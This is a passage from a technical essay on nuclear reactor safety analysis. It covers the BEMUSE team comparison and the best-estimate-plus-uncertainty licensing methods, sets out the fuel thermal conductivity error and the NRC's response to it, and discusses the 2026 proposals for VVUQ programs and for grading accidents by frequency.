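The organisers attributed the disagreement mainly to the best-estimate calculations and the input ranges. Because the teams differed in several ways at once, nobody can divide the disagreement exactly between these causes, but some results do isolate one cause.

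The clearest evidence about the plant models comes from exercises in which every team made the same change to one input. For Zion, the teams lowered the power of the hottest part of the fuel by the same proportion. The peak temperature fell by 5 degrees in UPC's calculation and by 108 degrees in GRS's, although both teams had divided the core in a similar way. Because the input change was the same, different ranges cannot explain the gap. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suggests that the codes use different formulas for the same kind of heat transfer, or switch from one kind to another at different moments. A similar exercise on LOFT gave even larger differences, and some teams' temperatures moved in opposite directions, but many of those changes were unrealistically large.

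Reventos and colleagues trace much of the spread for Zion to how teams modelled the vessel and the fuel rods. Some modelled the vessel in one dimension and others in three, which changed how much emergency water bypassed the core. Teams also differed in how closely they followed the recommended procedures.

The effect of the input ranges is clearest when two teams use the same code. GRS and the Czech team both ran ATHLET for LOFT, but for the second peak, GRS's upper bound was 28 degrees above its best estimate and the Czech team's was 207 degrees above its own. The number of inputs mattered much less than their ranges. GRS varied 49 inputs and had the narrowest band for the first peak, while the Korean organisation KINS varied 13 and had the widest. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, some teams set the ranges for important inputs too narrowly because they relied on expert judgement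 without enough experience of comparing the code with experiments.

The choice between sampling and CIAU affected timing most. On LOFT, CIAU gave a band 15.5 seconds wide for the start of accumulator injection, compared with 0.7 to 5.1 seconds for the other teams. The choice could also affect temperature. In one of Pisa's two analyses of Zion, the band for the first peak was 883 to 979 °C with only the error in temperature, and 519 to 1,095 °C once the error in timing was included. But the choice of method cannot explain why the teams that sampled their inputs disagreed with each other. Pisa's two best estimates for the first Zion peak, from different codes, were 150 degrees apart before it applied CIAU.

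Chance also contributed more than the organisers' conclusions suggest. The organisers considered the number of runs less important than the best estimate and the ranges, partly because CEA's bound for LOFT fell by only 21 degrees when it went from 100 runs to 1,003. But when CEA split its runs into groups of 59, the highest temperature varied between groups by about 150 degrees. That is nearly as much as the largest difference between the teams' upper bounds for the same peak, and four of the ten teams had made only 59 or 60 runs. Chance cannot explain the differences between best estimates, which involve no sampling.

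The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that the methods were mature enough for licensing, but also that the differences between teams "raise concerns about the validity of the results". The first conclusion is fair if it means that competent teams can carry out the procedure, but the results do not show that a second team repeating the analysis would get a similar bound.

### Conservative and realistic results for the same plant

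If one team analyses a plant by the conservative licensing route and another by the realistic one, part of the gap between their results will come from such differences between teams. A fair comparison of the two routes requires the same team to do both analyses with the same code and the same set of cells.

The German large-break calculation meets this condition. Its conservative result bounded the peak temperature but not the whole accident. GRS used ATHLET for both analyses, and in the conservative one it set five inputs to unfavourable values: reactor power, decay heat, the pellet-cladding gap, pellet conductivity, and accumulator water temperature. Glaeser attributes the high peak to the gap and the conductivity, which strongly affect the temperature. Other unfavourable values could have given a different result.

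Glaeser compares the shapes of the two curves but does not give a peak temperature for each. The best figure for the gap is still the reduction of about 390 degrees in the early study that Boyack and colleagues cite. That figure overstates what an applicant gains from BEPU, because the study added no allowance for uncertainty. In the CSAU demonstration, the allowance for the second reflood peak was 321 degrees before biases. The two figures come from different calculations, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable estimate of the gain, but they show that the allowance can offset much of the reduction.

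The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency expects users of conservative codes to disagree for the same reasons as users of best-estimate codes. BEMUSE did not test how much their results would differ.

### What agreement between teams can show

Agreement between teams is useful evidence against mistakes that only one team is likely to make, such as a wrong pipe length or a misread instruction. In one LOFT exercise, GRS used the highest value of an input where the instructions called for the lowest, and its result stood out because its calculated temperature fell while other teams' rose.

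Agreement is much weaker evidence against errors that the teams share. Averaging cannot remove these errors, just as it cannot remove a discrepancy common to all the tests. If each team's error had an individual part with a standard deviation of 60 °C and a shared part with one of 50 °C (both figures are invented), the error in the average of 14 teams would still have a standard deviation of about 53 °C. The scatter between the teams would reflect only the individual part. If the individual errors were small, the teams would agree closely but could all be wrong by 50 °C.

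The BEMUSE teams had much in common. Four of the ten in the LOFT comparison used RELAP5, and a fifth used MARS, a Korean code so similar that the organisers later grouped its results with RELAP5's. Several teams took their input ranges from the same earlier studies, including CSAU and the Uncertainty Methods Study. Codes with different names may also contain closure relations fitted to the same experiments, so a gap in those experiments can affect all of them. For Zion, the common input files and recommended ranges produced some of the agreement by design.

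When two teams' bands for the same quantity do not overlap, at least one band misses the true value, even if nobody knows that value. IRSN and CEA, for example, used the same code for Zion, but their best estimates for the start of accumulator injection were 2 seconds apart, while Baccou and colleagues give a band width of only 1.2 seconds. When bands do overlap, only a measurement can show whether they are right. The measurement is most convincing if the teams have not seen it and did not use that facility to set their ranges.

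## Licensed methods, and errors found after approval

Each team in BEMUSE analysed the same accident in its own way. In licensing, a manufacturer develops one method, describes it in a topical report, and asks the NRC to approve it. Operators then cite the approved report in their own licences. This avoids much repeated review, but an error that the reviewers miss affects every plant that uses the method.

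### Westinghouse and Framatome

The 1988 rule offered operators a way to raise their plants' output, but the NRC did not approve a CSAU-based method until 1996. Young, Bajorek and colleagues recall that CSAU's developers called it structured, traceable and practical, and that it drew some criticism when they first demonstrated it. A group led by Westinghouse still used it to build the large-break method that the NRC approved. NRC staff call this method CQD, short for code qualification document.

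CQD estimated the uncertainty with response surfaces. Its successor, ASTRUM (automated statistical treatment of uncertainty method), instead runs the code 124 times, which is enough for Wald's joint bound. Framatome's large-break method, which the NRC approved in April 2003, uses only 59 runs.

Once the NRC has approved a code, the manufacturer may not replace a formula in it without the NRC's consent, even if newer data support a better one. This keeps the code in use identical to the one the NRC reviewed, but it also slows corrections.

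The lower calculated temperatures did not always leave a large margin. Lyon (2012), in *10 CFR 50.54(f) Letter Courtesy Copies RE Thermal Conductivity Degradation*, lists eleven US reactors that used CQD or ASTRUM and had calculated peak temperatures above 2,000 °F (1,093 °C). They were less than 111 °C below the limit, whereas the CSAU demonstration had found a margin of about 350 °C. Some of these plants may have used the margin to raise their power, and others may have had little to begin with. The temperatures alone do not distinguish the two cases, but either way the plants had little room for an error in the method.

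Demand for more power also led Westinghouse to extend realistic analysis to smaller breaks. In *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model*, Frepoli and Ohkawa (2011) attribute the interest to operators, who wanted margin for power increases and more flexible operation, and to regulators, who were considering rules that accounted for the likelihood of different breaks. The resulting method, FULL SPECTRUM, covers breaks from the smallest to the largest.

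A small break develops differently from the large one described at the start. The reactor's pressure falls quickly at first. It then stays slightly above the pressure on the other side of the steam generators, which still remove heat, for up to several hundred seconds. Water collects in the loop seals, the U-shaped pipes between the steam generators and the pumps, and traps steam above the core. The trapped steam pushes the water level down, sometimes far enough to expose the fuel. When the steam pushes the water out of a loop seal, it escapes through the break and the level recovers. Boiling may then expose the fuel again before emergency water enters faster than water leaves through the break.

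The code must therefore predict when a loop seal will clear, a process that hardly matters in a large break. *System Level Phenomena Observed in the Westinghouse Full Spectrum LOCA Methodology* (Shockling, Frepoli and Ohkawa, 2011) describes a single ranking table for all break sizes. The table gives a high rank to the friction between steam and water in the loop seal and to their separation into layers. Even low-ranked phenomena must be included in the code or the method.

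Their calculations for a three-loop plant gave higher cladding temperatures for the larger breaks. They take this as confirmation that realistic analysis yields margin for small breaks. That inference is reasonable within limits, but all three work for Westinghouse, and the calculations used typical values for the uncertain inputs. The results therefore show how the temperature varies with break size but do not set an upper bound on it.

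### Atucha II in Argentina

Atucha II is a reactor cooled and moderated by heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Its fuel sits in channels inside a pressure vessel, and the channels separate the coolant from the cooler water that slows the neutrons. *The BEPU (Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty) Challenge in Current Licensing* (D'Auria, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2011) describes how a team at the University of Pisa and the plant's Argentine organisation used BEPU for Chapter 15 of the plant's safety report. That chapter covers all the accidents and disturbances the plant must withstand, grouped into nine families, so the scope was much wider than that of the US methods for loss of coolant.

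The applicant first gave the regulator a document on whether Argentine requirements allowed realistic analysis. A separate report then set out the method, and the regulator endorsed it before the team finished Chapter 15. This order keeps the applicant from spending years on a method that the regulator will reject, and lets the regulator judge the method before anyone knows whether its results are favourable.

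For each accident, the team first ran a calculation with every plant system working, including the ordinary control systems that many safety analyses leave out. It used the results to identify the system whose failure would do the most harm, rather than guessing in advance, and then repeated the calculation with that system failed. The plant's other parameters stayed at their normal values. The analysis therefore combines realistic starting conditions with a pessimistic assumption about equipment failure.

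The team used Pisa's CIAU method instead of sampling its inputs. Relevant experiments are harder to find for this plant because most of the evidence on loss of coolant comes from large integral facilities, such as LOFT, CCTF and UPTF, that represent reactors cooled by ordinary water. The team also needed several linked codes and about two dozen ways of dividing the plant into cells, each of which it had to check.

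D'Auria and colleagues say that the team had quantified the safety margins, but they give no final results because the first version of the chapter was still under internal review. Atucha II therefore shows that a regulator outside the United States accepted BEPU as the basis for a whole safety chapter, but not how much margin the method gained.

### Why used fuel conducts heat less well

An instructive error in approved realistic methods was that several approved fuel codes ignored the decline in the fuel pellet's ability to conduct heat as burnup rises. Burnup is the energy the fuel has produced per tonne of uranium, measured in gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t). As it increases, radiation damages the pellet's crystal structure and fission products accumulate in the pellet, and both make it a poorer conductor of heat.

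Vibrations of the crystal carry most of the heat in uranium oxide, and irregularities scatter them. A simplified formula for the conductivity is

k = 1 / (A + B · T + C · b)

where T is the absolute temperature and b the burnup. A represents the imperfections in fresh fuel, B · T the scattering of vibrations by one another, and C · b the effect of damage and fission products. A code that ignores degradation in effect sets C to zero.

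For a pellet that produces heat evenly and has a constant conductivity, the difference in temperature between centre and surface is

T_centre − T_surface = q / (4πk)

where q is the power per metre of rod. The average temperature of the pellet lies halfway between the two. The following invented example has a power of 25 kilowatts per metre and a pellet surface at 450 °C.

| Fuel | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Centre | Average |
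|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 3.0 | 1,113 °C | 782 °C |
| Partly used | 2.7 | 1,187 °C | 818 °C |
| Heavily used | 2.4 | 1,279 °C | 864 °C |

The heavily used pellet is 82 °C hotter on average than the fresh one at the same power. When the rod dries out at the start of a large break, this extra heat spreads into the cladding. The coolant removes part of it in a real accident, but without cooling the cladding would end up nearly 82 °C hotter too, because the pellet holds most of the rod's heat.

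In the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), the transcript of a meeting on the error, Paul Clifford of the NRC's staff gives a rule of thumb that for every 10 GWd/t of burnup, the fuel is 58 °F (32 °C) hotter than a code without degradation predicts. If that held up to the licensed limit of 62 GWd/t, the difference would reach about 200 °C. The error also distorts other results, because a hotter pellet expands more, which changes the gap between pellet and cladding and the strain on the cladding.

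Used fuel normally produces less power than fresh fuel, which partly compensates for its lower conductivity. In the example, a drop from 25 to 20 kilowatts per metre would cancel the 20% loss of conductivity. The hottest rod may therefore be a partly used one that has lost some conductivity but can still run at high power. An analyst who assumes that the freshest, most powerful fuel is always the hottest will not check partly used rods.

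### How the omission survived review

The system code starts its calculation from the fuel's pre-accident temperature, which comes from a separate fuel performance code. A reviewer could find no error in how the system code models the accident and still accept a result based on a starting temperature that was too low.

Part of the explanation is when the data became available. The temperature inside a working fuel rod is very hard to measure, and the best measurements came from the Halden test reactor in Norway. Clifford compared the dates of the published Halden tests with the dates on which the NRC approved each fuel code. The highest burnup in those tests was about 40 GWd/t before 1990, and later tests reached about 80 GWd/t. General Electric's older code GSTRM dated from a time when there were hardly any such data. A manufacturer might also have calibrated its code about four years before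 approval, so the data behind a code could be older than its approval date suggests.

This comparison included only the publicly available tests that the NRC used for its own fuel code, FRAPCON. Manufacturers could also pay for private tests at Halden, and committee member Sam Armijo believed General Electric had done so. The dates therefore explain why reviewers lacked conclusive evidence, but they do not show what every manufacturer knew.

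Manufacturers calibrated the codes in a way that helped hide the error. Fission produces gases, some of which escape from the pellet into the gap. Technicians can measure the escaped gas by puncturing a used rod, so there were plenty of data at high burnup. Armijo asked whether a code fitted to such data already contained the effect of lower conductivity, even if nobody had written it in. Clifford replied that such a code calculated the right amount of gas but at the wrong temperature.

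The rate at which gas moves through the pellet depends strongly on temperature, roughly as

D = D₀ · exp(−E / T)

If E is 20,000 kelvin and the code calculates a fuel temperature of 1,400 kelvin when the true temperature is 1,500, the exponential is too small by a factor of about 2.6. An analyst can restore the agreement by making D₀ 2.6 times larger. Measurements can't easily rule this out because, according to Ken Geelhood of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, nobody can readily measure the movement of gas within a grain. The calculated gas release then matches the data, but the calculated stored heat is still too low. As with RELAP4 and the LOFT tests, agreement on one quantity is little evidence that the code calculates another correctly.

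At the same meeting, Graham Wallis, by then a consultant to the committee, pointed out a different omission. Pellets in a long tube lean against one side, but FRAPCON assumes that they stay in the middle. Geelhood said that some manufacturers had modelled the leaning and found that it had little effect, and that it mattered mainly in newer fuel, before the gap closes. Clifford added that a large effect would have shown up in operating reactors, for example as heavy oxidation. That is a fair test for the cladding in normal operation, but it would not have revealed the conductivity error, because fuel with too much stored heat behaves normally until a pipe breaks.

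The last part of the delay came after enough data were available. Clifford said that Halden measurements from the 1990s onwards had supplied enough evidence of the effect, and Armijo estimated that specialists had known about it for 10 or 15 years. The NRC did not issue Information Notice 2009-23 on the subject until October 2009, and it added a supplement in October 2012. Older codes stayed in use because approvals did not expire and operators did not have to switch when the NRC approved a newer code. Michael Corradini, another committee member, thought that operators avoided new methods partly because they expected an endless series of review steps.

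### Why the uncertainty range did not cover it

Realistic methods treated the fuel's conductivity as uncertain, and the CSAU demonstration, for example, varied it. But a range protects against an error only if it includes the true value, and analysts set their ranges from the scatter of measurements around the formula in the code. If most of those measurements come from low-burnup fuel, the scatter can be small even when the formula is badly wrong for high-burnup fuel.

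In the example above, suppose an analyst gives the conductivity a range of 10% either side of the value for fresh fuel, or 2.7 to 3.3. The true value for heavily used fuel is 2.4, which is outside that range. However many runs the analyst makes, even the least favourable sample gives an average temperature 46 °C below the real one.

Burnup always lowers the fuel's conductivity, and the burnup is known, so the formula should include this loss. The range should cover only the error that remains. A range of 20% either side of 3.0 would just reach 2.4, but only a few runs would use a value near 2.4, whereas every run for heavily used fuel should. Other runs would use conductivities above 3.0, which such fuel cannot have.

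Geelhood gave the standard deviation of FRAPCON's calculated temperatures, with degradation included, as 5 to 7%. The operators of Halden had told him informally that their measurements were accurate to within 50 °C, about the same as the difference between his code and their data. Joy Rempe, a committee member, was less satisfied, because there were few tests above 50 GWd/t, and she wanted repeat tests to establish how reproducible the results were. Thermocouples also drift in a reactor, because radiation gradually turns their metals into other elements.

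The error also affects conservative calculations that take their starting temperatures from the same fuel code. Appendix K explicitly requires analysts to evaluate the pellet's conductivity as a function of burnup, but they could not do so correctly without the missing data. In a conservative calculation, other pessimistic assumptions may happen to compensate for the error. A realistic method deliberately removes most of that margin, so it depends more on having a complete list of uncertainties.

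### The corrections at the plants

In December 2011, Westinghouse told the NRC that the error could raise the peak cladding temperature at one of its plants by more than 100 °F (56 °C). The NRC's press release does not name the plant. On December 13, the agency warned in Information Notice 2011-21 that the calculated temperature at some plants could exceed 2,200 °F.

On February 16, 2012, the NRC sent formal demands for information about the eleven reactors with calculated peaks above 2,000 °F: Beaver Valley 1 and 2, Braidwood 2, Byron 2, Catawba 1 and 2, D.C. Cook 1 and 2, Kewaunee, and McGuire 1 and 2. According to Lyon, the agency wanted to determine whether to modify, suspend or revoke their licences. Power Magazine reports that another 23 plants using Westinghouse's models received informational copies. One of these was Watts Bar 1, whose calculated peak was below 2,000 °F.

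A year later the NRC had 50 to 60 reports on the error from operators. Chris Jackson of the NRC's staff told the committee that the estimated effect ranged from little or nothing to "200 or 300 degrees", evidently Fahrenheit. For a plant that had calculated exactly 2,000 °F, the outcomes would be as follows:

| Correction | New peak | Margin to 2,200 °F |
|---|---|---|
| +20 °F | 2,020 °F | 180 °F |
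| +100 °F | 2,100 °F | 100 °F |
| +200 °F | 2,200 °F | None |
| +300 °F | 2,300 °F | 100 °F over the limit |

These examples are illustrations, and the plants with the largest corrections may not be those with the least margin. But the examples show that an error as large as those found at some plants could use up all the remaining margin at a plant in this group.

Manufacturers checked their calculations one by one, found that some remained conservative despite the error, and applied correction factors to others. An analyst may also offset the error by assuming lower power for used fuel, if the original calculation assumed full power. The operator must then make sure that used fuel stays within the lower limit. IEEE Spectrum's *NRC Asks Owners of 11 Westinghouse Fueled Nuclear Plants* cites a newspaper report that some reactors might have to run at lower temperatures, and so produce less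 electricity.

Credits of this kind need the same scrutiny as the original error. If a correction adds 100 °F and the operator removes 90 °F of conservatism elsewhere in the analysis, the reported temperature rises by only 10 °F. The result may be right, but the operator has used up margin that might have covered the next unknown error.

### The duty to report errors

Section 50.46(a)(3) contains the 1988 rule's reporting requirements, including the 50 °F (28 °C) threshold. A 30-day report must include a schedule for a new analysis or other action to show that the plant meets the rule. If the corrected result violates one of the five criteria, the operator must propose immediate steps to restore compliance. Part 21 of the regulations separately requires manufacturers to report defects that matter to safety.

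Exceeding the 50 °F threshold calls for attention but does not by itself mean that a plant is in danger. The operator of a plant with 600 °F of margin must report a 60 °F error within 30 days, even though the plant remains far below the limit. Jackson explained that the NRC's staff did not think a 20 °F correction justified making an operator act before new methods were due in 2016 or 2017, but a 200 °F correction might call for something more drastic.

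The reporting duty begins when somebody recognises an error and estimates its effect. Measurements at Halden did not include an estimate of the peak cladding temperature at Catawba or Cook, so they could accumulate for years without triggering a report. The NRC tried to address this when it approved PRIME, a newer fuel code from General Electric's fuel company, Global Nuclear Fuel. The approval requires the company to compare PRIME with new test data and send the NRC a letter on the results every five years, starting in 2015. For a new Halden test, the company would simulate the rod's history with PRIME and compare the result with the measurements.

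Committee members disagreed about this condition. Armijo feared that every new experiment would require a new analysis, even if the results changed nothing. Wallis worried that the duty would discourage research by making each discovery create more work. William Shack replied that the company could write that the new data agreed with the old, and that it was responsible for looking at new data anyway. Shack's argument seems stronger because the condition required only a letter every five years, and especially because the lack of such a check had just let one error persist for more than a decade.

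The condition still does not require operators to adopt a better code. Switching is fairly easy at plants with General Electric fuel, because their licences refer to one general document that the company updates regularly, and operators may use each new version as soon as the NRC approves it. For Westinghouse plants, the staff asked the company to include a plan for retiring its older fuel code, PAD4, when it submitted the replacement, PAD5. A review by the International Atomic Energy Agency had suggested more generally that approvals should expire after a fixed time. Armijo accepted the idea, but thought five years much too short and agreed when Wallis suggested twenty. A test rod may need seven or eight years at Halden, so a very short approval period would often end before there was anything new to consider.

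### Changing a method under section 50.59

Section 50.59 allows operators to make many changes to a plant without asking the NRC first, but gives them little freedom to change methods of calculation. An operator needs a licence amendment for any "departure" from a method described in the plant's safety report. Without one, it may alter an element of the method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and may switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use.

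The Commission wrote this restriction in 1999 to protect the margins it had relied on in its licensing decisions. By design, an operator can usually make a change without review if it brings the calculated result closer to the limit, but a change that moves the result away from the limit needs review, even when the new calculation is more accurate.

To judge a change to the plant, the operator must also use the same method to calculate conditions before and after the change. Suppose an old method gives a peak temperature of 1,150 °C and a new one gives 1,050 °C for the same plant, and a modification raises the peak by 30 °C under either method. If the operator compared 1,150 °C from the old method with 1,080 °C from the new one, the modification would seem to have lowered the peak by 70 °C.

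In the preamble to its July 2026 proposal, the NRC argues that these limits now discourage better analysis. Computers are far faster than in 1999, more data are available, and developers can improve a method much more often than the agency can review it. An operator may therefore keep an inferior method because switching to a better one would require an amendment. The history of the conductivity error gives this argument some support, since operators were slow to replace fuel codes that specialists knew were deficient.

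### The proposed section 50.221

The July 2026 proposal would add a section, 50.221, setting requirements for a voluntary program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). The NRC would approve the program instead of every change to a method, which would free the program's owner from some of these reviews. The proposal also includes a separate section, 50.46a, on emergency cooling.

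An organisation that chose this route would have to do the following:

1. Decide which models and simulations the program covers.
2. Establish a process for demonstrating that they are credible, meaning that they deserve trust for their intended use.
3. Match the rigour of the work to the risk that the model carries.
4. Use only those covered models that have successfully completed the process.

The NRC would not accept one general process for all evaluation methods, because their physics, numerical techniques and uncertainties differ too much. It would have to approve the program for each method separately, and each new version would have to meet the approved program's criteria. The agency cites two similar developments elsewhere, the US Food and Drug Administration's November 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models and a standard for verification, validation and uncertainty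 quantification (VVUQ) that the aviation industry is writing.

Draft guide DG-1468 describes a program that the NRC would accept. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' letter of July 24, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the program's central idea is that the organisation assigns a risk level to each modelling activity, based on how much a decision depends on the model and what an error could lead to. The letter describes the approach as applying to models of low or medium risk, which implies that the NRC would continue to review high-risk models directly. An emergency cooling calculation for a plant close to the temperature limit should rank high by either measure, but an organisation that assigns its own risk levels and wants to avoid a review has a reason to rank it lower.

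The committee supports the package at a high level but cautions that, while established manufacturers have the operating experience and test data that a VVUQ program needs, developers of advanced reactors may find one difficult to set up. It concludes that the guidance seems aimed largely at existing plants and may need broadening. The NRC, by contrast, expects the change to be particularly useful for advanced reactors, because their developers could improve their methods as data came in without repeated full reviews.

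The two positions are partly compatible. A developer with little data gains most from being able to update its methods quickly, but it is also least able to show at the outset that its process catches errors. The regulator could approve the process for minor changes first, then extend the approval to larger ones as measurements accumulate.

The committee also wants the guide to define "modeling and simulation", which could include accident codes, risk assessments, digital twins (running computer models of a particular plant) and structural calculations. It warns that developing such a broad rulemaking so quickly could produce contradictions, and that removing prescriptive requirements must not introduce new weaknesses. A separate part of the package would let operators use risk estimates to approve some plant changes themselves. The committee recommends that early NRC audits of this part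 focus on how operators judge safety margins. For the same reason, it would make sense to audit the first changes to methods that operators approve themselves.

The conductivity error is a useful test of the proposal. A good VVUQ program would require the fuel code to predict measured temperatures as well as gas release over the full range of burnup, and would require a new comparison when new data appeared. It would also let the operator correct the code without waiting years for approval. But a code tuned to gas release could have passed if the program required only a match to data the code's developers had chosen.

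When the NRC reviews a manufacturer's fuel code, its specialists run comparison calculations using the latest version of FRAPCON, which a separate group develops and which has included the loss of conductivity since around 2000. A manufacturer's internal program may lack this independent check, since its staff may share the assumptions that went into the code. If the NRC stops reviewing individual changes, the approved program or later inspections would have to include such calculations to preserve the check.

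The public comment period ended on August 31, 2026. At a meeting that month, the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026.

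## Deciding which accidents get conservative and which realistic treatment

The Atucha II team combined realistic starting conditions with a pessimistic assumption about equipment failure. Such mixtures are common because analysts choose how pessimistic to be separately for the code, the equipment and the state of the plant. A regulator may also demand more pessimism for some accidents than for others. The July 2026 proposal would base the degree of pessimism largely on how often an accident is likely to happen.

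### The IAEA's four options

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards that many countries adopt in their own regulations. The IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) gives four options for analysing an accident:

| Option | Code | Availability of equipment | Initial and boundary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
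| Combined | Best estimate | Conservative | Conservative |
| BEPU | Best estimate | Conservative | Best estimate, some at their most unfavourable |
| Realistic | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |

"Realistic" here refers only to a nominal calculation, which is a best-estimate run with no estimate of its uncertainty. US rules also use the word for BEPU.

Appendix K is an example of the fully conservative option. The IAEA says that analysts rarely choose this option now, and suggests it only where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. The German large-break calculation, which used a realistic code with pessimistic inputs, is an example of the combined option. That option is common for design basis accidents, which a plant's safety systems must be able to control.

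BEPU uses less conservative inputs because they are very unlikely to all take their worst values together. If ten independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being in the worst part of their range, the chance that all ten are is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Some combinations are physically impossible. For example, the highest decay heat and the most uneven power distribution occur at different times in the life of a fuel load, so even a conservative analysis need not combine them.

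Many analysts mix the combined option with BEPU, using realistic values for inputs with plenty of data and pessimistic values for the rest. BEPU is distinctive because the analyst combines the uncertainties statistically.

The IAEA classes the first three options as conservative, in decreasing order, and advises against nominal calculations for design basis accidents. On this view, an operator who moves from Appendix K to BEPU is choosing a less conservative method that still counts as conservative.

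### What stays pessimistic in a BEPU analysis

The table shows that BEPU normally keeps conservative assumptions about equipment. The most important is the single failure. Besides the broken pipe and any damage it causes, the analyst assumes that one component of the safety systems fails, and picks the failure that does the most harm. For instance, an emergency diesel generator might fail to start and leave some pumps without power.

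Sampling this failure like any other uncertain input would nearly remove it from the result. If a generator fails to start once in 100 attempts, a 59-run analysis has a 55% chance of never including the failure, and an event that happens only 1% of the time can have almost no effect on the 95th percentile. Under the single-failure rule, every run includes the failure.

US rules also require the analyst of a loss-of-coolant accident to assume that the plant loses offsite power, so the emergency pumps must wait for the diesel generators. The IAEA makes this assumption optional. It advises analysts to ignore ordinary control systems that would help, but to include those that would make the accident worse. Analysts give operators no credit for acting until a cautiously chosen time has passed, such as 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

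A 95/95 bound therefore applies to an accident in which several other things have already gone wrong. This makes the bound more cautious than one would expect from the percentages, but less useful for predicting what operators will see. The IAEA considers a nominal calculation appropriate for justifying the actions operators should take.

### Grading by frequency

Draft guide DG-1454, part of the July 2026 package, would sort accidents by the frequency of the initiating event, the fault that starts the accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes the thresholds in its July letter. The middle column below converts them to frequencies for a fleet of 100 reactors.

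| Frequency per reactor-year | In a fleet of 100 reactors | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Once a century or more often | Traditional conservative methods |
| From 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁴ | Once in 100 to 10,000 years | Best-estimate methods, with key uncertainties evaluated |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Less than once in 10,000 years | None, unless another regulation requires it |

"Conservative" in the top row probably has the IAEA's broad meaning. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a presentation for an August public meeting, lists Regulatory Guide 1.203 among the traditional methods, but applicants also use that guide to develop best-estimate models.

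In the middle row, the analyst may assume that all equipment, including equipment outside the safety systems, works unless the initiating event disables it. The analyst must also show sufficient safety margins and adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The IAEA is stricter about equipment and advises against counting on ordinary operating systems even in these rarer accidents, because the initiating event may have disabled them.

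The case for grading rests on a simple product. If f is the frequency of an accident and p is the chance that the result exceeds the limit when the accident happens, the limit is exceeded with a frequency of

F = f · p

An accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ and a 5% chance of exceeding the limit has an exceedance frequency, F, of 5 × 10⁻⁶. An accident ten times rarer has the same F if its chance of exceeding the limit is 50%. A regulator who wants the same protection against both can therefore accept much weaker assurance that the rarer one will stay within the limit.

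This argument requires a reliable value of f. DG-1454 partly accounts for uncertainty in f by comparing its upper 95% confidence bound with the threshold. Suppose two events both have a best-estimate frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the upper bound for one is three times the best estimate, or 9 × 10⁻⁵, that event qualifies for best-estimate treatment. If the upper bound for the other is ten times the best estimate, or 3 × 10⁻⁴, that event needs conservative treatment. Analysts therefore have to treat an event more cautiously when its frequency is less certain, which applies the logic of BEPU to f.

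The result also depends on what analysts count as one event. Ten similar pipe breaks, each with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fall below the upper threshold individually, but their combined frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁴. Without rules for grouping, an applicant could get lighter treatment by dividing events more finely.

The committee calls the approach viable but says it grades only frequency. It suggests adding acceptance criteria for the consequences in each category, as in the Licensing Modernization Project's approach for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The project's approach also classifies whole event sequences instead of initiating events. If a fault with a frequency of 10⁻³ leads to serious trouble only when an independent system with a failure probability of 10⁻³ also fails, the sequence has a frequency of 10⁻⁶. The initiating event belongs in the top row of the table, even though the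 sequence is a thousand times rarer. The committee expects confusion because the two approaches also use different cut-offs and define "design basis event" differently.

It also questions DG-1454's statement that compliance with the existing regulations inherently provides adequate defence in depth. Those regulations came from experience with large water-cooled reactors. A new type of reactor may have weaknesses that the regulations don't address, and its developers have little operating data for estimating frequencies.

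The new definitions would go into Part 50. Part 53, a separate risk-informed framework for commercial plants of any reactor type, has its own restrictions on changes to calculation methods. The proposal would relax these in the same way as section 50.59, for operators with an approved program under section 50.221.

### Cliff-edge effects

A best-estimate result can look safe and still lie close to a cliff-edge effect, which the IAEA defines as an abrupt transition to severely abnormal conditions after a small change in a parameter or input.

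In an invented example, the nominal calculation has emergency water reaching the core after 30 seconds and the cladding peaking at 1,120 °C, 84 degrees below the limit. Each further second of delay adds 10 °C, so the peak reaches 1,200 °C after eight more seconds. Beyond that point, the reaction with steam produces heat faster than the coolant can remove it, and the temperature runs away. A calculation with five seconds of further delay gives 1,170 °C and shows nothing unusual, but one with ten seconds shows the runaway.

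The IAEA recommends such sensitivity calculations whenever analysts use a best-estimate method without quantified uncertainty. It warns that changing one parameter at a time can mislead, because the effects of several changes may add up. In the example, a five-second delay might be harmless alone but not when combined with slightly higher power.

This check takes less work than a full BEPU analysis, but the analyst still has to know whether a ten-second delay is plausible. If nobody has studied the range of the input, the analyst may stop the test before reaching the value at which the result changes sharply.

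That difficulty is greatest for severe accidents, in which the core melts. The IAEA recommends nominal calculations for them as far as practicable, and accepts that quantifying the uncertainty may be impractical because the physics is complex and experiments are scarce. The rarity of these accidents may justify accepting more risk, but grading by frequency can give the least formal treatment of uncertainty to the accidents whose physics is least known.

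### How the NRC chose the transition break size

The proposed section 50.46a, which operators could choose instead of section 50.46, would apply grading within a single type of accident, the loss-of-coolant accident. The present analysis requirements, including the 95% probability of meeting the criteria, would still apply to pipe breaks up to the transition break size. Larger breaks would count as beyond-design-basis accidents. Operators would still have to show that the plant could cope with them, up to a double-ended rupture of the largest pipe, but could use less demanding assumptions.

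The NRC developed the transition break size about 20 years ago for an earlier version of the rule. Because it had no large breaks to count, it used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements from specialists. The specialists estimated how often pipes of different sizes would break as their material degraded, and the NRC published the results in 2008.

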